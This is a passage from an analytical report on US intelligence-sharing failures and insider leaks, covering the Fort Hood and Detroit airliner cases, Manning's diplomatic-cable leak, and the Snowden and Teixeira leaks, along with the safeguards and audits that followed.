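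The second task force consulted Hasan's army evaluations, in which his superiors had presented his fixation on violent Islamist extremism as valuable research on counterterrorism. Its investigators concluded that he had written the messages for legitimate research. They did not tell his commanders or the army's security officials that he was corresponding with a suspected terrorist. Members of the first task force thought the inquiry "slim" but dropped the matter to avoid a bureaucratic confrontation. Neither task force told FBI headquarters, although the FBI had created a national task force to be the hub for the local ones.

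Hasan kept writing, and the FBI never linked his later messages to the first ones. Lieberman and Collins traced this partly to the detailees' lack of access to key information. The Congressional Research Service quotes their finding that detailees "have often lacked adequate access to databases and training" even though the FBI relied on them to lead investigations. The task forces were meant to combine the agencies' knowledge, but a detailee could work in an FBI office without being able to search everything the FBI had. The senators feared that the task forces were becoming "appendages of the FBI".

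The Defense Department and the FBI disagreed about whether a military detailee was supposed to be the main channel for telling the military what the task force had learned. They also disagreed about which of them should lead the investigation of a serving soldier. The FBI made it easier to share information with the department after the attack, but in 2011 the senators found that the larger disputes had not been resolved.

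Better access might have shown the investigators how serious the correspondence had become, but it would not have solved everything. The second task force had already decided that the first messages were harmless, and it had enough information to alert Hasan's commanders if it had wanted to. The army had even more information, since Hasan had displayed his views openly. The senators concluded that the Defense Department should have disciplined or discharged him on the evidence it already had. Overall, they found that the FBI and the Defense Department together had enough information to detect Hasan's radicalisation, though neither had any specific warning of the attack. They also acknowledged that people who act alone are among the hardest attackers to detect, and that the Constitution limits what the government may do about a citizen's opinions.

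### The Detroit airliner

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to set off explosives on Northwest Airlines Flight 253 from Amsterdam as it descended towards Detroit. The device failed to detonate properly, and passengers and crew stopped him. His father had warned officials at the US embassy in Nigeria that his son might have become radicalised.

After the father's warning, embassy officials recommended that the government put Abdulmutallab on the No Fly List. Staff at CIA headquarters and the NCTC decided that they had only enough evidence to enter him in a general database of people with possible terrorist links, which did not stop anyone from boarding an aircraft. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) found that the staff had applied the watchlist rules too rigidly. Analysts did not believe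 they could give extra weight to a warning like the father's. The consular officer also missed that Abdulmutallab held a valid US visa. The committee thought that a search by passport number, or one that allowed for inexact matches, would probably have found it.

The committee listed 14 points of failure. In three of them, information did not reach someone who could have used it:

- Some offices within the CIA never received relevant reports, although nobody had meant to keep the reports from them.
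- The CIA did not circulate a key report until after the attack. The committee recommended that agencies stop letting such work wait when staff go on temporary assignments, which suggests that an absence caused the delay.
- An FBI counterterrorism analyst could not open reports that were already in the FBI's systems, because someone had set up her computer profile wrongly.

A fourth point combined a failure to distribute reports with a failure to connect them. Most of the remaining points concerned people who had access and did not use it well. A regional division of the CIA did not search databases that held relevant reports. An office in the CIA's Counterterrorism Center searched for the name too narrowly and missed the key reports. The NCTC's watchlisting staff did no further research. The NCTC's analysts, who had a legal duty to bring such reports together, had "the responsibility and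 the capability" to do so but did not.

President Obama described this as a failure "to integrate and understand the intelligence that we already had". The White House (2010) review blamed human error and "systematic breakdowns", and the House Intelligence Committee's 2026 review agreed that a lack of sharing was not the main problem. The Senate's list mostly supports that judgement, though it shows that some sharing failures remained after eight years of reform. The administration also had some reason to prefer this explanation, since a failure to share would have suggested that the 2004 reforms had not worked.

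According to the Senate committee, the analysts missed the connection partly because they were concentrating on threats to American interests in Yemen, where the al-Qaeda branch behind the plot was based, and gave less thought to an attack on the United States. Officials told the committee that the reports about Abdulmutallab were among thousands, and that other threats had seemed more pressing. The committee also found that no agency "saw itself as being responsible for tracking and identifying all terrorism threats", although Congress had created the NCTC as the main body for integrating intelligence about them. The 9/11 Commission had similarly concluded that nobody was in charge of the search for Mihdhar.

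The analysts' tools also made it harder to find and connect reports. Senators Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, in additional remarks to the committee's report, described analysts who had to search several databases one after another on top of their daily work. The NCTC could not follow every lead by computer and depended on its analysts to remember what they had read elsewhere. An analyst with legal access to all the relevant databases could therefore still miss a report in one of them.

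The committee nevertheless wanted to widen access as well as improve search. It asked the CIA to circulate counterterrorism reports within two days and to let analysts from any agency read its internal operational messages if they had a need to know. A separate panel, appointed by the Director and led by John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, endorsed three of the committee's classified recommendations but opposed one that would have expanded access to certain counterterrorism information. The committee stood by its proposal. The details remain secret, but the public findings support better search tools, and making someone responsible for each threat, more than they support wider access. The centre with the widest access was among those that missed the plot, and the FBI analyst was held back more by an incorrect computer profile than by the access rules.

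Partly because of the two attacks, new guidelines in 2012 from the Director, the Attorney General and the NCTC let the centre obtain and keep more data from other federal databases. The House Intelligence Committee said in 2026 that it was still unclear whether the rules properly balanced this access against Americans' privacy.

### What improved, and how anyone would know

Officials say that sharing has helped to stop plots, and they most often cite the case of Najibullah Zazi, whom the FBI arrested in 2009 before he could bomb the New York subway. In May 2011 they credited the operation against Osama bin Laden to cooperation between the CIA, the NSA and the agency that analyses satellite imagery. The Congressional Research Service repeats these claims but does not show which reports the agencies shared, or what would have happened without them.

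Better evidence is hard to get. The House committee points out that agencies often have to hide a successful operation to protect its sources, while failures appear in the press. Even when the public learns of a foiled plot, nobody can be sure that it would have succeeded. The Detroit attack was unusual because it failed only in its last moments, so investigators could reconstruct what each agency had known without any loss of life. A month later Thomas Kean, who had chaired the 9/11 Commission, said the bomber had done the country "a favor". ODNI's *Report to the Director of National Intelligence*, the account by the Director's own panel, opens with that remark.

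The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, put the sharing of terrorism information on its list of high-risk government activities in 2005 and removed it in 2017. GAO's tests for leaving the list concern management, which is easier to measure than attacks prevented. They include whether agencies have committed leaders, a plan and a way to measure progress. The removal is good evidence that the agencies were running the programme better, but little evidence of how many attacks it prevented.

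The House committee's review, led by members of both parties, came out on 31 August 2026, shortly before the twenty-fifth anniversary of 9/11. It concluded that intelligence sharing "has greatly improved since 9/11", partly because better technology gives analysts across the agencies access to one another's reports. It also thought that reforms to sharing between intelligence and law enforcement seemed to have worked against people in the United States who coordinated openly with foreign terrorist groups. This finding does not cover attackers who act alone, whom sharing is less likely to catch because agencies may have little information about them to share. The committee oversees the agencies, has supported the reforms and gave no figures, but several of its findings are unfavourable, which makes its praise more credible.

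The committee found that officers in the field write many operational messages that do not "meet threshold" for a formal report, and that those messages may never leave the agency. It compared them with the CIA's undistributed cables about one of the hijackers. It also found that information still does not always pass smoothly between intelligence officers and law enforcement, and that departments outside the intelligence agencies, such as Agriculture and Commerce, receive too little information.

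Agencies have recently begun to publish more analysis internally, where their own senior leaders can read it but other agencies cannot. The committee called this a "worrying trend" that cuts analysts off from one another's judgements and could make their assessments worse. Directive 501 covers analysis as well as raw reports, so an analyst elsewhere should be able to learn that such a paper exists and ask for it. The review does not say whether agencies are exempting these papers from discovery or simply leaving them out. It records that the Director's office, which hears the final appeal when an agency refuses to share, began cutting its staff and functions in August 2025, and that some people fear the cuts will weaken its efforts to bring the agencies together.

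## Manning and the diplomatic cables, 2010

In 2006 the State Department put many of its diplomatic cables, the messages that embassies exchange with Washington, into a database that soldiers and analysts outside the department could search. This was much of what the 9/11 Commission had wanted every agency to do. Four years later Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq then known as Bradley Manning, copied about 250,000 of the cables and gave them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents. Critics of the post-9/11 reforms blamed the leak on the principle of "need to share", while defenders blamed it on a lack of safeguards. The evidence mostly supports the defenders, although Manning could reach the cables only because the government had opened them to far more people than had any use for them.

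### How the cables got onto SIPRNet

The Pentagon built SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, in the mid-1990s as a private internet for information classified up to Secret. Teresa Takai, the Pentagon's chief information officer, and Thomas Ferguson, one of its senior intelligence officials, told the Senate in March 2011 that the network linked about 2,000 military locations and had between 400,000 and 500,000 Defense Department users, all with at least a Secret clearance (*Joint Statement for the Record*, 2011). Encryption and physical protection kept outsiders off it. Each organisation chose which of its files to share with the rest of the network, and a search returned links to every file the searcher could open.

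The State Department could already share cables without SIPRNet. It sent them automatically to more than 65 agencies, each of which had told the department what it wanted and passed the cables on to its own staff. That arrangement depends on somebody predicting what people will need, which the WMD Commission had thought impossible on a computer network. Warrick (2010), in *WikiLeaks cable dump reveals flaws of State Department's information-sharing tool*, reported in the Washington Post that the Director of National Intelligence and the Defense Department agreed in 2005 to pay for a database that cleared staff across the government could search for themselves.

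The database, called Net-Centric Diplomacy, opened in 2006. Users could search it by date, subject line or reference number and subscribe to feeds of new cables. More than 200 embassies and other posts were routinely contributing that year, according to the State Department's *SIPDIS adds RSS, Advanced Search, and Concise Displays* (2006), one of the leaked cables. Embassy staff sent a cable to the database by adding a six-letter code, SIPDIS. Officials told Warrick that staff often added it by rote, without fully understanding what it meant, and that nobody had made clear what to share. One official mentioned embarrassing remarks about Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, and asked whether a soldier needed to see them. In The Foreign Service Journal (2011), Susan Johnson, the president of the diplomats' professional association, asked whether ambassadors had understood how many people could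 read cables with the code, and whether anyone had identified the risks.

At first the database won praise. John Negroponte, then Director of National Intelligence, wrote in January 2007 that the State Department had set an example for other agencies. In May 2010, the month of Manning's arrest, a later Director, Dennis Blair, asked the department to add officials' e-mails to the database. Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State, refused.

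Under the 9/11 Commission's design, an analyst who found a report might still have to ask permission to read it. Net-Centric Diplomacy, the diplomatic database, left out that step and let anyone on SIPRNet read the full text of its cables without a password.

This happened partly because each department relied on the other to limit who could read the cables. *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012), the transcript of a March 2011 hearing of the Senate's homeland security committee, contains both explanations. Patrick Kennedy, the State Department's under secretary for management, said it would be "a grave mistake" for his department to decide which lieutenant or private in another agency should see which cable. The agency that received the cables had to control access to them. Ferguson said that on SIPRNet the owner of each site decided who could open it. Each policy was reasonable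 for its intended cases, but together they left nobody checking whether a reader needed a cable.

### What Manning took, and how

Manning arrived in Iraq in late 2009 to provide intelligence support for a combat brigade. Over the next few months she copied about 90,000 reports from the war in Afghanistan, about 400,000 from Iraq and more than 250,000 cables. The cables came to about 1.6 gigabytes, according to the Guardian, one of the newspapers that published them. That would fit on three CDs. The Congressional Research Service contrasts this with the leaks of earlier decades, when people had to carry paper files out of the office, photocopy them overnight or at weekends and return them before anyone noticed. Prosecutors later showed that Manning had used Wget, a free program that downloads pages automatically, so she did not have to open the cables one by one.

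Manning could copy the files because the Pentagon allowed copying to removable media in war zones. Many agencies in the United States had blocked it for a decade or more. In Iraq and Afghanistan, troops had to move data quickly between SIPRNet and other systems, including those of allied forces, and commanders did not want to slow them down. "We took that risk," Ferguson told the senators. Emptywheel's *One Year After Collateral Murder Release* pointed out that the Pentagon had already promised to restrict removable media in 2008, after malicious software got in on a thumb drive. The Pentagon blocked thumb drives, but Manning copied the files to CDs.

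Nobody was watching for unusual downloads either. In 2008 the Pentagon began installing monitoring software called the Host Based Security System. By the time of the leak it covered about 40 per cent of the machines in the United States and none in the war zones, where the networks were, in Ferguson's words, "cobbled together". He said that officials had trusted people with clearances and worried mostly about outside intruders. Full coverage might not have been enough, because the software mainly controlled and reported copying to discs. The add-on meant to flag suspicious behaviour was still in testing a year after the leak. Susan Collins, the committee's senior Republican, said that her credit card company could detect an odd charge almost instantly, yet the military had missed more than a quarter of a million downloads in under two months.

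The government learned of the leak from Adrian Lamo, a former hacker, after Manning told him about it in online chats in May 2010. Otherwise, it might not have known until the documents were published.

Manning's superiors had reasons to be concerned about her before then. Collins cited press reports that she had mental health problems, had assaulted a colleague, and had been deployed against her supervisors' recommendation. The assault came in May 2010, after Manning had copied the cables, so acting on it could not have prevented the leak. But the advice against deploying her came before she had access to anything in Iraq. Collins compared the case with that of Nidal Hasan, whose army superiors had also seen alarming behaviour and not acted on it. Ferguson said the Pentagon had not trained supervisors to recognise such signs, and that some who suspected a problem feared that reporting it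 would reflect badly on them. The signs justified a closer look at Manning's access, but they would not have identified her as a leaker, because many soldiers are troubled and very few of them leak documents.

### Closing the gaps

WikiLeaks released the Afghan reports in July 2010, the Iraq reports in October and the first cables on 28 November. The State Department had worried since August that the cables might come out, and had told its ambassadors to study what the database contained, but it left the database open to SIPRNet users until late November. According to *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy* (2011), the department then kept the database on JWICS, a network for more highly classified information with fewer users, and continued to send cables to the 65 agencies.

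An article in The Washington Times (2010) called the withdrawal a "knee-jerk response" that could bring back the intelligence failures of the 1990s. Kennedy told the senators that his department was holding nothing back. It had sent out 2.4 million cables by other routes while posting about 250,000 to the database, and it was still sending them at the same rate. These numbers are reassuring about the supply of cables, but an analyst with SIPRNet but not JWICS could no longer search the whole collection for a name, and had to hope that someone had sent the right cable to the right office.

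Kennedy described a possible remedy in which cleared staff would search a new website that showed only each cable's subject line and similar details, then ask their own agency for the text. This would have been much closer to what the 9/11 Commission had recommended in 2004.

The Pentagon acted faster on copying. By March 2011 it had disabled writing to removable media on about 88 per cent of SIPRNet machines. The rest, mostly in war zones, could still write to discs under strict controls, such as shared kiosks where two people had to be present. Senator Joseph Lieberman, the committee's chairman, asked whether this would slow down operations against terrorists. Ferguson replied that troops could "still move at the same speed". He had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, the Pentagon had gained very little by letting so many people copy files on their own.

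Other repairs took longer. The Pentagon planned to finish installing monitoring software on SIPRNet by June 2011 and to issue 500,000 smart cards, which identify each user, by the end of 2012. It also set up what officials called its first formal programme for checking whether its components followed the rules for classified networks, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2012). The same officials argued that knowing about the monitoring would deter "willful mischief". That is plausible for people who hope to stay hidden, but less so for those who expect to be caught and leak anyway.

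President Obama extended the repairs to the whole government in October 2011 with Executive Order 13587. The order made the heads of agencies that use classified computer networks responsible for both sharing and protecting the information on those networks. It set up a single steering committee to oversee both tasks, a partial step towards the single office that the WMD Commission had proposed. It also created an Insider Threat Task Force under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, and required each agency to run a programme to detect insiders. The task force's minimum standards, issued in November 2012, required agencies to monitor what users did on classified networks.

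According to the Markle Foundation, the official in charge of the Information Sharing Environment said the order "supports, codifies, and accelerates ongoing work". The foundation's task force had designed the trusted network that the 9/11 Commission endorsed. Congress had also required the intelligence agencies that year to have an automated system for detecting insider threats by October 2013.

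### The trial and the damage

Manning pleaded guilty to some charges in February 2013. In July a military judge convicted her of most of the others, including six under the Espionage Act, but acquitted her of aiding the enemy, the most serious charge. In August the judge sentenced her to 35 years in prison. President Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017, and she left prison that May after seven years in custody.

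Officials disagreed about how much harm Manning had done. Kennedy told Warrick that the diplomatic consequences were "as bad as it gets", because the department had lost trust built up over many years. Takai and Ferguson told Congress that the leaks had endangered people who had cooperated with the United States. But Robert Gates, the Defense Secretary, told reporters in November 2010 that he expected the consequences for foreign policy to be fairly modest.

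Gates had set up a task force under the Defense Intelligence Agency to examine the files. He wrote to the Senate in August 2010 that it had so far found no sensitive intelligence sources or methods in the Afghan reports, though he thought the Afghans named in them were at risk. Robert Carr, the general who led the task force, testified at Manning's sentencing that he knew of nobody killed because the files had named them. The government was seeking a long sentence and had a strong reason to present any such death it knew of, so Carr's testimony is good evidence that there were few, if any.

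Other kinds of harm are much harder to count, because there is no record of what informants and foreign ministers chose not to say. Kennedy reported that some foreign governments had become less willing to share information, and Lieberman said that foreign leaders had told him, half-jokingly, that they hoped their conversations would not appear on WikiLeaks, but neither gave figures. The danger also grew after the first reviews, because WikiLeaks published all the cables in September 2011 without removing names.

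Evidence that leaks do harm by stopping people from talking has the same weakness as evidence that secrecy does harm by keeping reports from analysts, because both require estimating the value of information that nobody received.

### Did sharing cause the leak?

Mike Rogers, a Michigan Republican, became chairman of the House Intelligence Committee in January 2011. In an interview published by Federal News Network, he said of information sharing, "I think we have almost overdone it," and added that "need-to-share got us in trouble with WikiLeaks".

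The history of the cable database supports part of this. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence requested and paid for the database because of the criticism that followed 9/11. In a briefing reproduced in GrogNews' *SecDef on WikiLeaks and Diplomatic Cables* (2010), Gates said that the failure to "connect the dots" had also led officials to share much more information, especially at the front. Without these decisions, an army analyst in Iraq would have had no way to collect cables from embassies around the world.

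Rogers' explanation works less well for the other files. The reports from Iraq and Afghanistan were the military's own records of the wars, and Manning was a military intelligence analyst. A strict need-to-know rule might have kept her from reading some of the Afghan reports, but she needed many of the Iraq reports for her work. These two sets made up about two-thirds of the documents she took. She could copy them, like the cables, because her computer let her write to a disc and nobody was checking.

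In February 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service, Rogers called for "smart access", a system that would identify users and catch the few who abused their access without punishing everyone else. He did not want to return to the old rules, and his proposal was close to what his opponents wanted.

Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA and the CIA, accepted the link between the reforms and the leaks but not Rogers' conclusion. He told The Cipher Brief that today's vulnerabilities came from the response to criticism after 9/11, but that "nobody required us to increase information sharing and do it stupidly". He had led agencies during those years, so he was partly criticising his own generation of officials. Testifying to the Senate for the Markle task force, Baird Budinger and Smith (2011) similarly said in *Ten Years After 9/11* that controls should have been in place before the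 government opened the cables to so many people. The task force was defending its own proposal, as were Lieberman and Collins, who had written the 2004 law. But the task force had asked for safeguards from the beginning.

The Markle Foundation's *Creating a Trusted Network for Homeland Security* (2003) called for more sharing in a system that consistently protected sensitive information. By July 2006, the year the cable database opened, the task force was again asking for technology to audit what users did, and its co-chair said that the government had not done enough, as FCW's *Markle suggests ways info sharing, security can coexist* (2006) reported. In 2007 Congress passed a law, written by Lieberman and Collins, that required audit capabilities on classified systems. The gap between these requests and the network that Manning used was wide:

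| Safeguard | Who had asked for it | SIPRNet in early 2010 | Repairs by March 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong proof of each user's identity | Markle Foundation, 2003; WMD Commission, 2005 | Mostly passwords, and none on the cable database | Smart cards due by the end of 2012 |
| No copying to discs | WMD Commission, 2005 | Thumb drives blocked, CDs allowed in war zones | Copying disabled on about 88 per cent of machines |
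| Audits and alerts | Markle Foundation, 2003; Congress, 2007 | Monitoring software on some machines in the United States, none in war zones | Wider installation; alerts for odd behaviour still in testing |
| Search first, then ask for the text | 9/11 Commission, 2004 | Full text of cables open to any user | Cables withdrawn; a search of subject lines under consideration |

Strong identity checks alone would not have stopped Manning, since she was an authorised user working at her own post. A block on discs would have made it much harder to remove any of the three sets. An alert for mass downloads might have led somebody to question her after the first set, before she reached the cables. If the database had shown only subject lines, she would have had to request the cables one at a time, and would have struggled to explain why a brigade in Iraq needed a quarter of a million of them.

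Officials had some excuses for the delay. The networks in the war zones were a mixture of systems, so technicians had to adapt the monitoring software to each one. Takai and Ferguson said that passwords did not work well for thousands of users, and that the most capable commercial monitoring tools were expensive even on small, uniform networks. These difficulties help explain why the Pentagon had not finished the more ambitious controls by 2010, but not why it let so many people in war zones write to CDs, since it changed that rule within months once it decided to. The record therefore supports Hayden on copying and auditing.

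It is harder to limit what each person may read. Collins wanted access to depend on a person's position and subject, with a supervisor's approval for anything else, but she warned that officials could draw the categories so narrowly that analysts would again lack what they needed. Takai and Ferguson expected difficulty in defining the many roles and deciding what each should see. They thought such a system could keep a financial analyst out of intelligence files, but a general intelligence analyst would still need "enormous amounts of data". Manning was a general intelligence analyst, so role-based limits could have kept her from cables about Germany, but she could still have read most of the reports from Iraq. Only controls on copying or a prompt alert could have kept her from taking those reports.

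## Snowden and Teixeira: leaks after controls were tightened

In October 2011, in response to Manning's leak, President Obama ordered agencies to protect and monitor their classified networks. Nine months later Edward Snowden, a contractor who maintained computers for the NSA in Hawaii, began copying its files in bulk, and in 2013 he passed secrets to journalists. In 2022 Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, began posting secrets to a chat group on Discord. Unfinished controls partly explain these leaks, but both men also had access because they kept the systems running, and most of what they took had nothing to do with their work. Teixeira's colleagues caught him reading intelligence several times, and his supervisors did not tell security officials what they knew.

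### An administrator in Hawaii

Snowden moved to the NSA's Hawaii centre in March 2012 as an employee of Dell, which supplied the agency with computer support. His job included moving large numbers of files between internal servers. The fullest official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). The committee's staff did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, to avoid disturbing a future prosecution, and relied on officials who had read the co-workers' statements. Snowden and his supporters rejected the conclusions, according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016). They mainly objected to the claims about his motives and honesty. The committee's description of how he took the files is more reliable because it draws on the NSA's forensic work.

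Snowden began mass downloads on 12 July 2012 with Wget, the free program Manning had used, and a similar tool. Both were on the classified network for administrators' legitimate use. Where internal web pages had numbered addresses, he wrote short scripts to fetch every page. He used his administrator's privileges to search colleagues' personal network drives, and talked several co-workers into giving him their log-in credentials so that he could open files he couldn't open from his own account. One of them later lost his clearance and resigned. The committee concluded that none of this took advanced computer skills.

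Another administrator noticed that Snowden's network drive held far more data than most people's and asked him why. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job. The NSA's alerts for abnormal traffic did not go off, because he routinely moved large amounts of data for work. Software that detects unusual behaviour compares it with normal behaviour, and an administrator's normal work looks a lot like theft. An alert for mass downloads would probably have worked much better against Manning.

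The NSA logged everything that users did on ordinary desktop computers connected to its network. Snowden asked instead for a desktop machine that only displayed a virtual computer running on a server. Many people at the centre had this setup, and he needed no special approval. The committee found that the setup opened a loophole, but the government has blacked out how he used it to copy files to removable media.

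In March 2013 he moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, as an analyst helping to defend military networks, and gained access to more documents. His new desk did not have the same arrangement as his old one, so he drove twenty minutes back to his former building after hours to copy files, though he had no work there. In May he asked for medical leave and flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen reported him to NSA security on 5 June, the day the Guardian published its first story.

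Officials estimate that Snowden removed about 1.5 million documents from the NSA's own network and from JWICS, which serves all the intelligence agencies. By August 2016 the press had published or mentioned less than 0.1 per cent of them.

The agencies had also failed to share a warning about Snowden. He had worked for the CIA, where a supervisor recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour in about seven months. When he applied for NSA work in 2009, NSA staff checked the clearance database that the agencies share and found nothing against him. An entry appeared about three weeks later, but nothing alerted the NSA. In 2010 the CIA refused him access because of that entry, yet he went back to the NSA in 2012. In between, a government background-check contractor had reinvestigated him without speaking to his CIA supervisors, and had obtained character references only from his mother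 and his girlfriend. The committee was unsure whether the NSA would have treated him differently if it had known. Still, critics of "need to share" tend to overlook that a better exchange of information between agencies would have made this leak less likely.

### Forty fixes and an audit

The committee named three fairly simple changes that would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he could take. The NSA could have used software to detect malicious use of tools such as Wget. It could have disabled removable media on machines whose users did not need them, much as the WMD Commission had recommended, and required two people for every transfer to such media. Snowden left five months before Congress's deadline for automatic detection of insider threats.

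After the leak, Congress ordered the NSA to apply a "two person rule" to its most powerful administrators and some in the tier below. Under such a rule, an administrator would need an accomplice or have to fool a colleague to steal files. Snowden did fool colleagues, so the rule might not have stopped him, but it would have kept him from working alone and unobserved in an empty building.

The NSA began its own programme of 40 measures, called Secure the Net, in June 2013. Two years later it told Congress that 34 were complete. Congress then asked the DoD Inspector General, the Defense Department's internal auditor, to check. The auditors chose seven measures that concerned privileged access, meaning the extra powers of people who run the systems, and reported in August 2016:

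| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Design a new system that ties administrators' powers to their tasks | Done |
| Count the administrators | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done; auditors saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited |
| Require two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly done; some high-risk users left out |
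| Use technology to monitor what privileged users do | Not effectively done |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done; the number rose |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data to and from removable media | Not done; the number rose |

The NSA had not known how many privileged users it had or how many people could move data to removable media. Staff had counted privileged users in a spreadsheet that they no longer had, and the list of people with data-transfer rights had become corrupted in the months before the leak. The agency made people reapply. It then compared the number of applicants for data-transfer rights with an earlier estimate that its own officials called unsubstantiated, counted the difference as a reduction, and marked the measure complete. The auditors wanted it to use the new count as the starting point for cuts. A senior NSA technology official told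 them that the agency had been more concerned with taking an action than with assessing specific risks.

In its reply, the NSA called its progress "a good news story" and said it had acted tactically because the danger was urgent. It also complained that policy changes such as "need to share versus need to know", along with a new computing system for all the agencies, had transformed the work of its technical staff. The auditors accepted that the NSA had reduced some risks and that nobody could eliminate them all. A growing network may need more administrators, but the government has blacked out the numbers, so the public cannot tell whether the increase was reasonable. The NSA had also reported a cut that did not happen.

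A follow-up audit, the DoD Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), came more than four years after Snowden fled to Hong Kong and is even more heavily redacted. One legible recommendation was that the NSA identify every desktop computer on its network and decide how to monitor those whose users it was not yet monitoring. For most of the recommendations, the NSA had either not agreed to act or not proposed steps that satisfied the auditors.

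### An airman on the night shift

Teixeira joined the Air National Guard in 2019 and received a Top Secret clearance, with access to compartmented information, in June 2021. He maintained computers, including terminals connected to JWICS, for the 102nd Intelligence Wing at a base on Cape Cod. The FBI believes he began posting classified information as early as February 2022, at first as paragraphs of text. He became worried that someone would see him transcribing documents in the secure area, so he took them home, and from around January 2023 he posted photographs of them. Some described troop locations in a war then under way. The FBI arrested him on 13 April 2023, when he was 21.

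The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) listed four occasions when people in his unit saw something wrong:

- In July or August 2022 someone saw him viewing intelligence on Top Secret websites. His supervisor heard about it, but nobody wrote it down.
- On 15 September a colleague saw him copying intelligence onto a sticky note. He was told to shred it, but nobody checked what it said or whether he had. His supervisor and a colleague wrote a memo, and he was ordered to stop research he had no need to do.
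- On 25 October he asked very detailed questions at an intelligence briefing and tried to answer others with what seemed to be Top Secret information. His superiors ordered him to stop his "deep dives" and wrote a second memo.
- On 30 January 2023 a colleague saw him reading intelligence again. More senior members of the squadron learned of three of the incidents, and security officials received a much milder version without the memos.

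The inspector general found that three people in Teixeira's supervisory chain knew they had a duty to report him and intentionally did not. Some feared that security officials might "overreact". He estimated that a report from any of them could have shortened the leak by several months. It could not have prevented the first posts, which began before anyone noticed him. But the photographs began only after the first three incidents, so cutting off his access in the autumn would probably have kept the photographed documents off the internet.

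Air Force instructions were inconsistent about who should be told about a security problem, and some other members of the unit wrongly thought that telling a supervisor was enough. Supervisors also had reasons to handle problems informally. Many of the wing's airmen were on federal duty, so any formal punishment had to go through a unit in Maryland, which took time. A supervisor could avoid this by writing a memo.

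These reasons resemble those of Manning's supervisors and the incentives to withhold information that the 9/11 Commission described. This time the Air Force punished silence, disciplining 15 people, from staff sergeant to colonel, according to Defense One (2023). WBUR's *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case* (2023) reported that the penalties included removal from command. Supervisors now have some reason to fear keeping quiet, although one set of punishments after a famous leak may not influence many people for long.

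### Need to know on a shared network

Many people in the wing believed that anyone with a clearance and a JWICS account could read whatever was on the network. The Air Force Inspector General traced this partly to the government's definition of need to know. The usual definition leaves the decision to the person who holds a secret, but on a network readers can open a page themselves. Some security standards for compartmented information also forbid people from seeking out anything not essential to their own work, but most guidance omits this rule. The inspector general thought that leaving the decision to the holder was no longer enough.

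The wing's leaders had also blurred the need-to-know rule by encouraging technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings, an effort they called "know your why", so that the technicians would understand why the network mattered. The inspector general judged the briefings improper because they included more highly classified material than the technicians needed. The briefings also made it harder for a colleague to challenge someone like Teixeira, who could reasonably say that his bosses wanted him to take an interest.

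At night, when there were no intelligence missions, a crew of three had the secure building to themselves. Their main job was to keep the heating and air conditioning running and answer the telephone, and each could spend hours alone. Nobody controlled or monitored printing, so any of them could have printed large numbers of Top Secret documents without being noticed. The blocks on copying to discs that the Pentagon introduced after Manning's leaks would not have prevented this.

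Of the 199 wing members inspectors spoke to, 80 per cent said security training was ineffective. Members described following one another through secure doors and leaving classified computers unlocked. The Air Force had an office that combined warning signs about possible insiders, but it depended largely on units to report them. Investigators had also found some negative information about Teixeira during his background check. It did not disqualify him, but nobody passed it to his unit, which might otherwise have acted sooner.

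A stricter rule for technicians would barely hinder intelligence work. Unlike the FBI's *Cole* investigators, Teixeira was not investigating a case, and the inspector general said he needed access to the system but not to the intelligence on it. The harder problem is technical, because a person who can repair a server can often read what is on it.

### The Pentagon's review and the sentence

In April 2023 the Department of Defense (2023) ordered a 45-day review of its security programmes. In the meantime it told its components to check whether they were following existing standards, one of which required them to appoint a Top Secret control officer and record the receipt, copying and transfer of Top Secret documents. After the review, a defence official blamed ambiguous policies that became less consistent "further out into the department", CBS News reported. The Pentagon said it would clarify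 need to know, create a central system for tracking its secure rooms, and require Top Secret control officers, although its rules already required them.

Lloyd Austin, then Defense Secretary, gave officials 90 days to set up a joint office for insider threats that would oversee user monitoring, DefenseScoop reported. He also set a 28 August deadline for a phased plan to tighten control of access to classified data. These orders were sensible, but the Pentagon had a poor record of carrying out earlier ones. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Review of DoD OIG-Issued Reports Related to Protecting Classified Information* (2023), 185 of the 690 recommendations auditors had made over the previous decade were still open that May.

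Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024 to six counts of wilfully retaining and transmitting national defence information. In November a federal judge in Boston sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Snowden has remained in Russia and has never stood trial.

### How the cases differ from Manning's

| | Manning, 2009–10 | Snowden, 2012–13 | Teixeira, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Intelligence analyst | Contract administrator, then analyst | Computer technician |
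| Did the job require reading the material? | Much of the Iraq material, but not the cables | Mostly not | No |
| How the secrets got out | CDs | Removable media | Notes and memory, then paper |
| Warning signs | Distress, and advice against deploying her | CIA concerns, an unusually full drive | Four incidents of seeking or using intelligence |

The warning signs in Teixeira's case were by far the most useful, and no new software was needed to catch him. Many administrators have full drives, but very few technicians keep reading intelligence after their superiors order them to stop.

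Wider sharing still made both later leaks worse. Snowden's scripts collected pages that belonged to agencies other than the NSA. Teixeira, a technician at an Air National Guard base, could read intelligence from well beyond his own wing. Before 2001, when agencies kept more in their own files, each man would probably have found less. But neither needed a sharing policy to get his account, because every secret network needs someone to maintain it.

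### What secrecy had hidden

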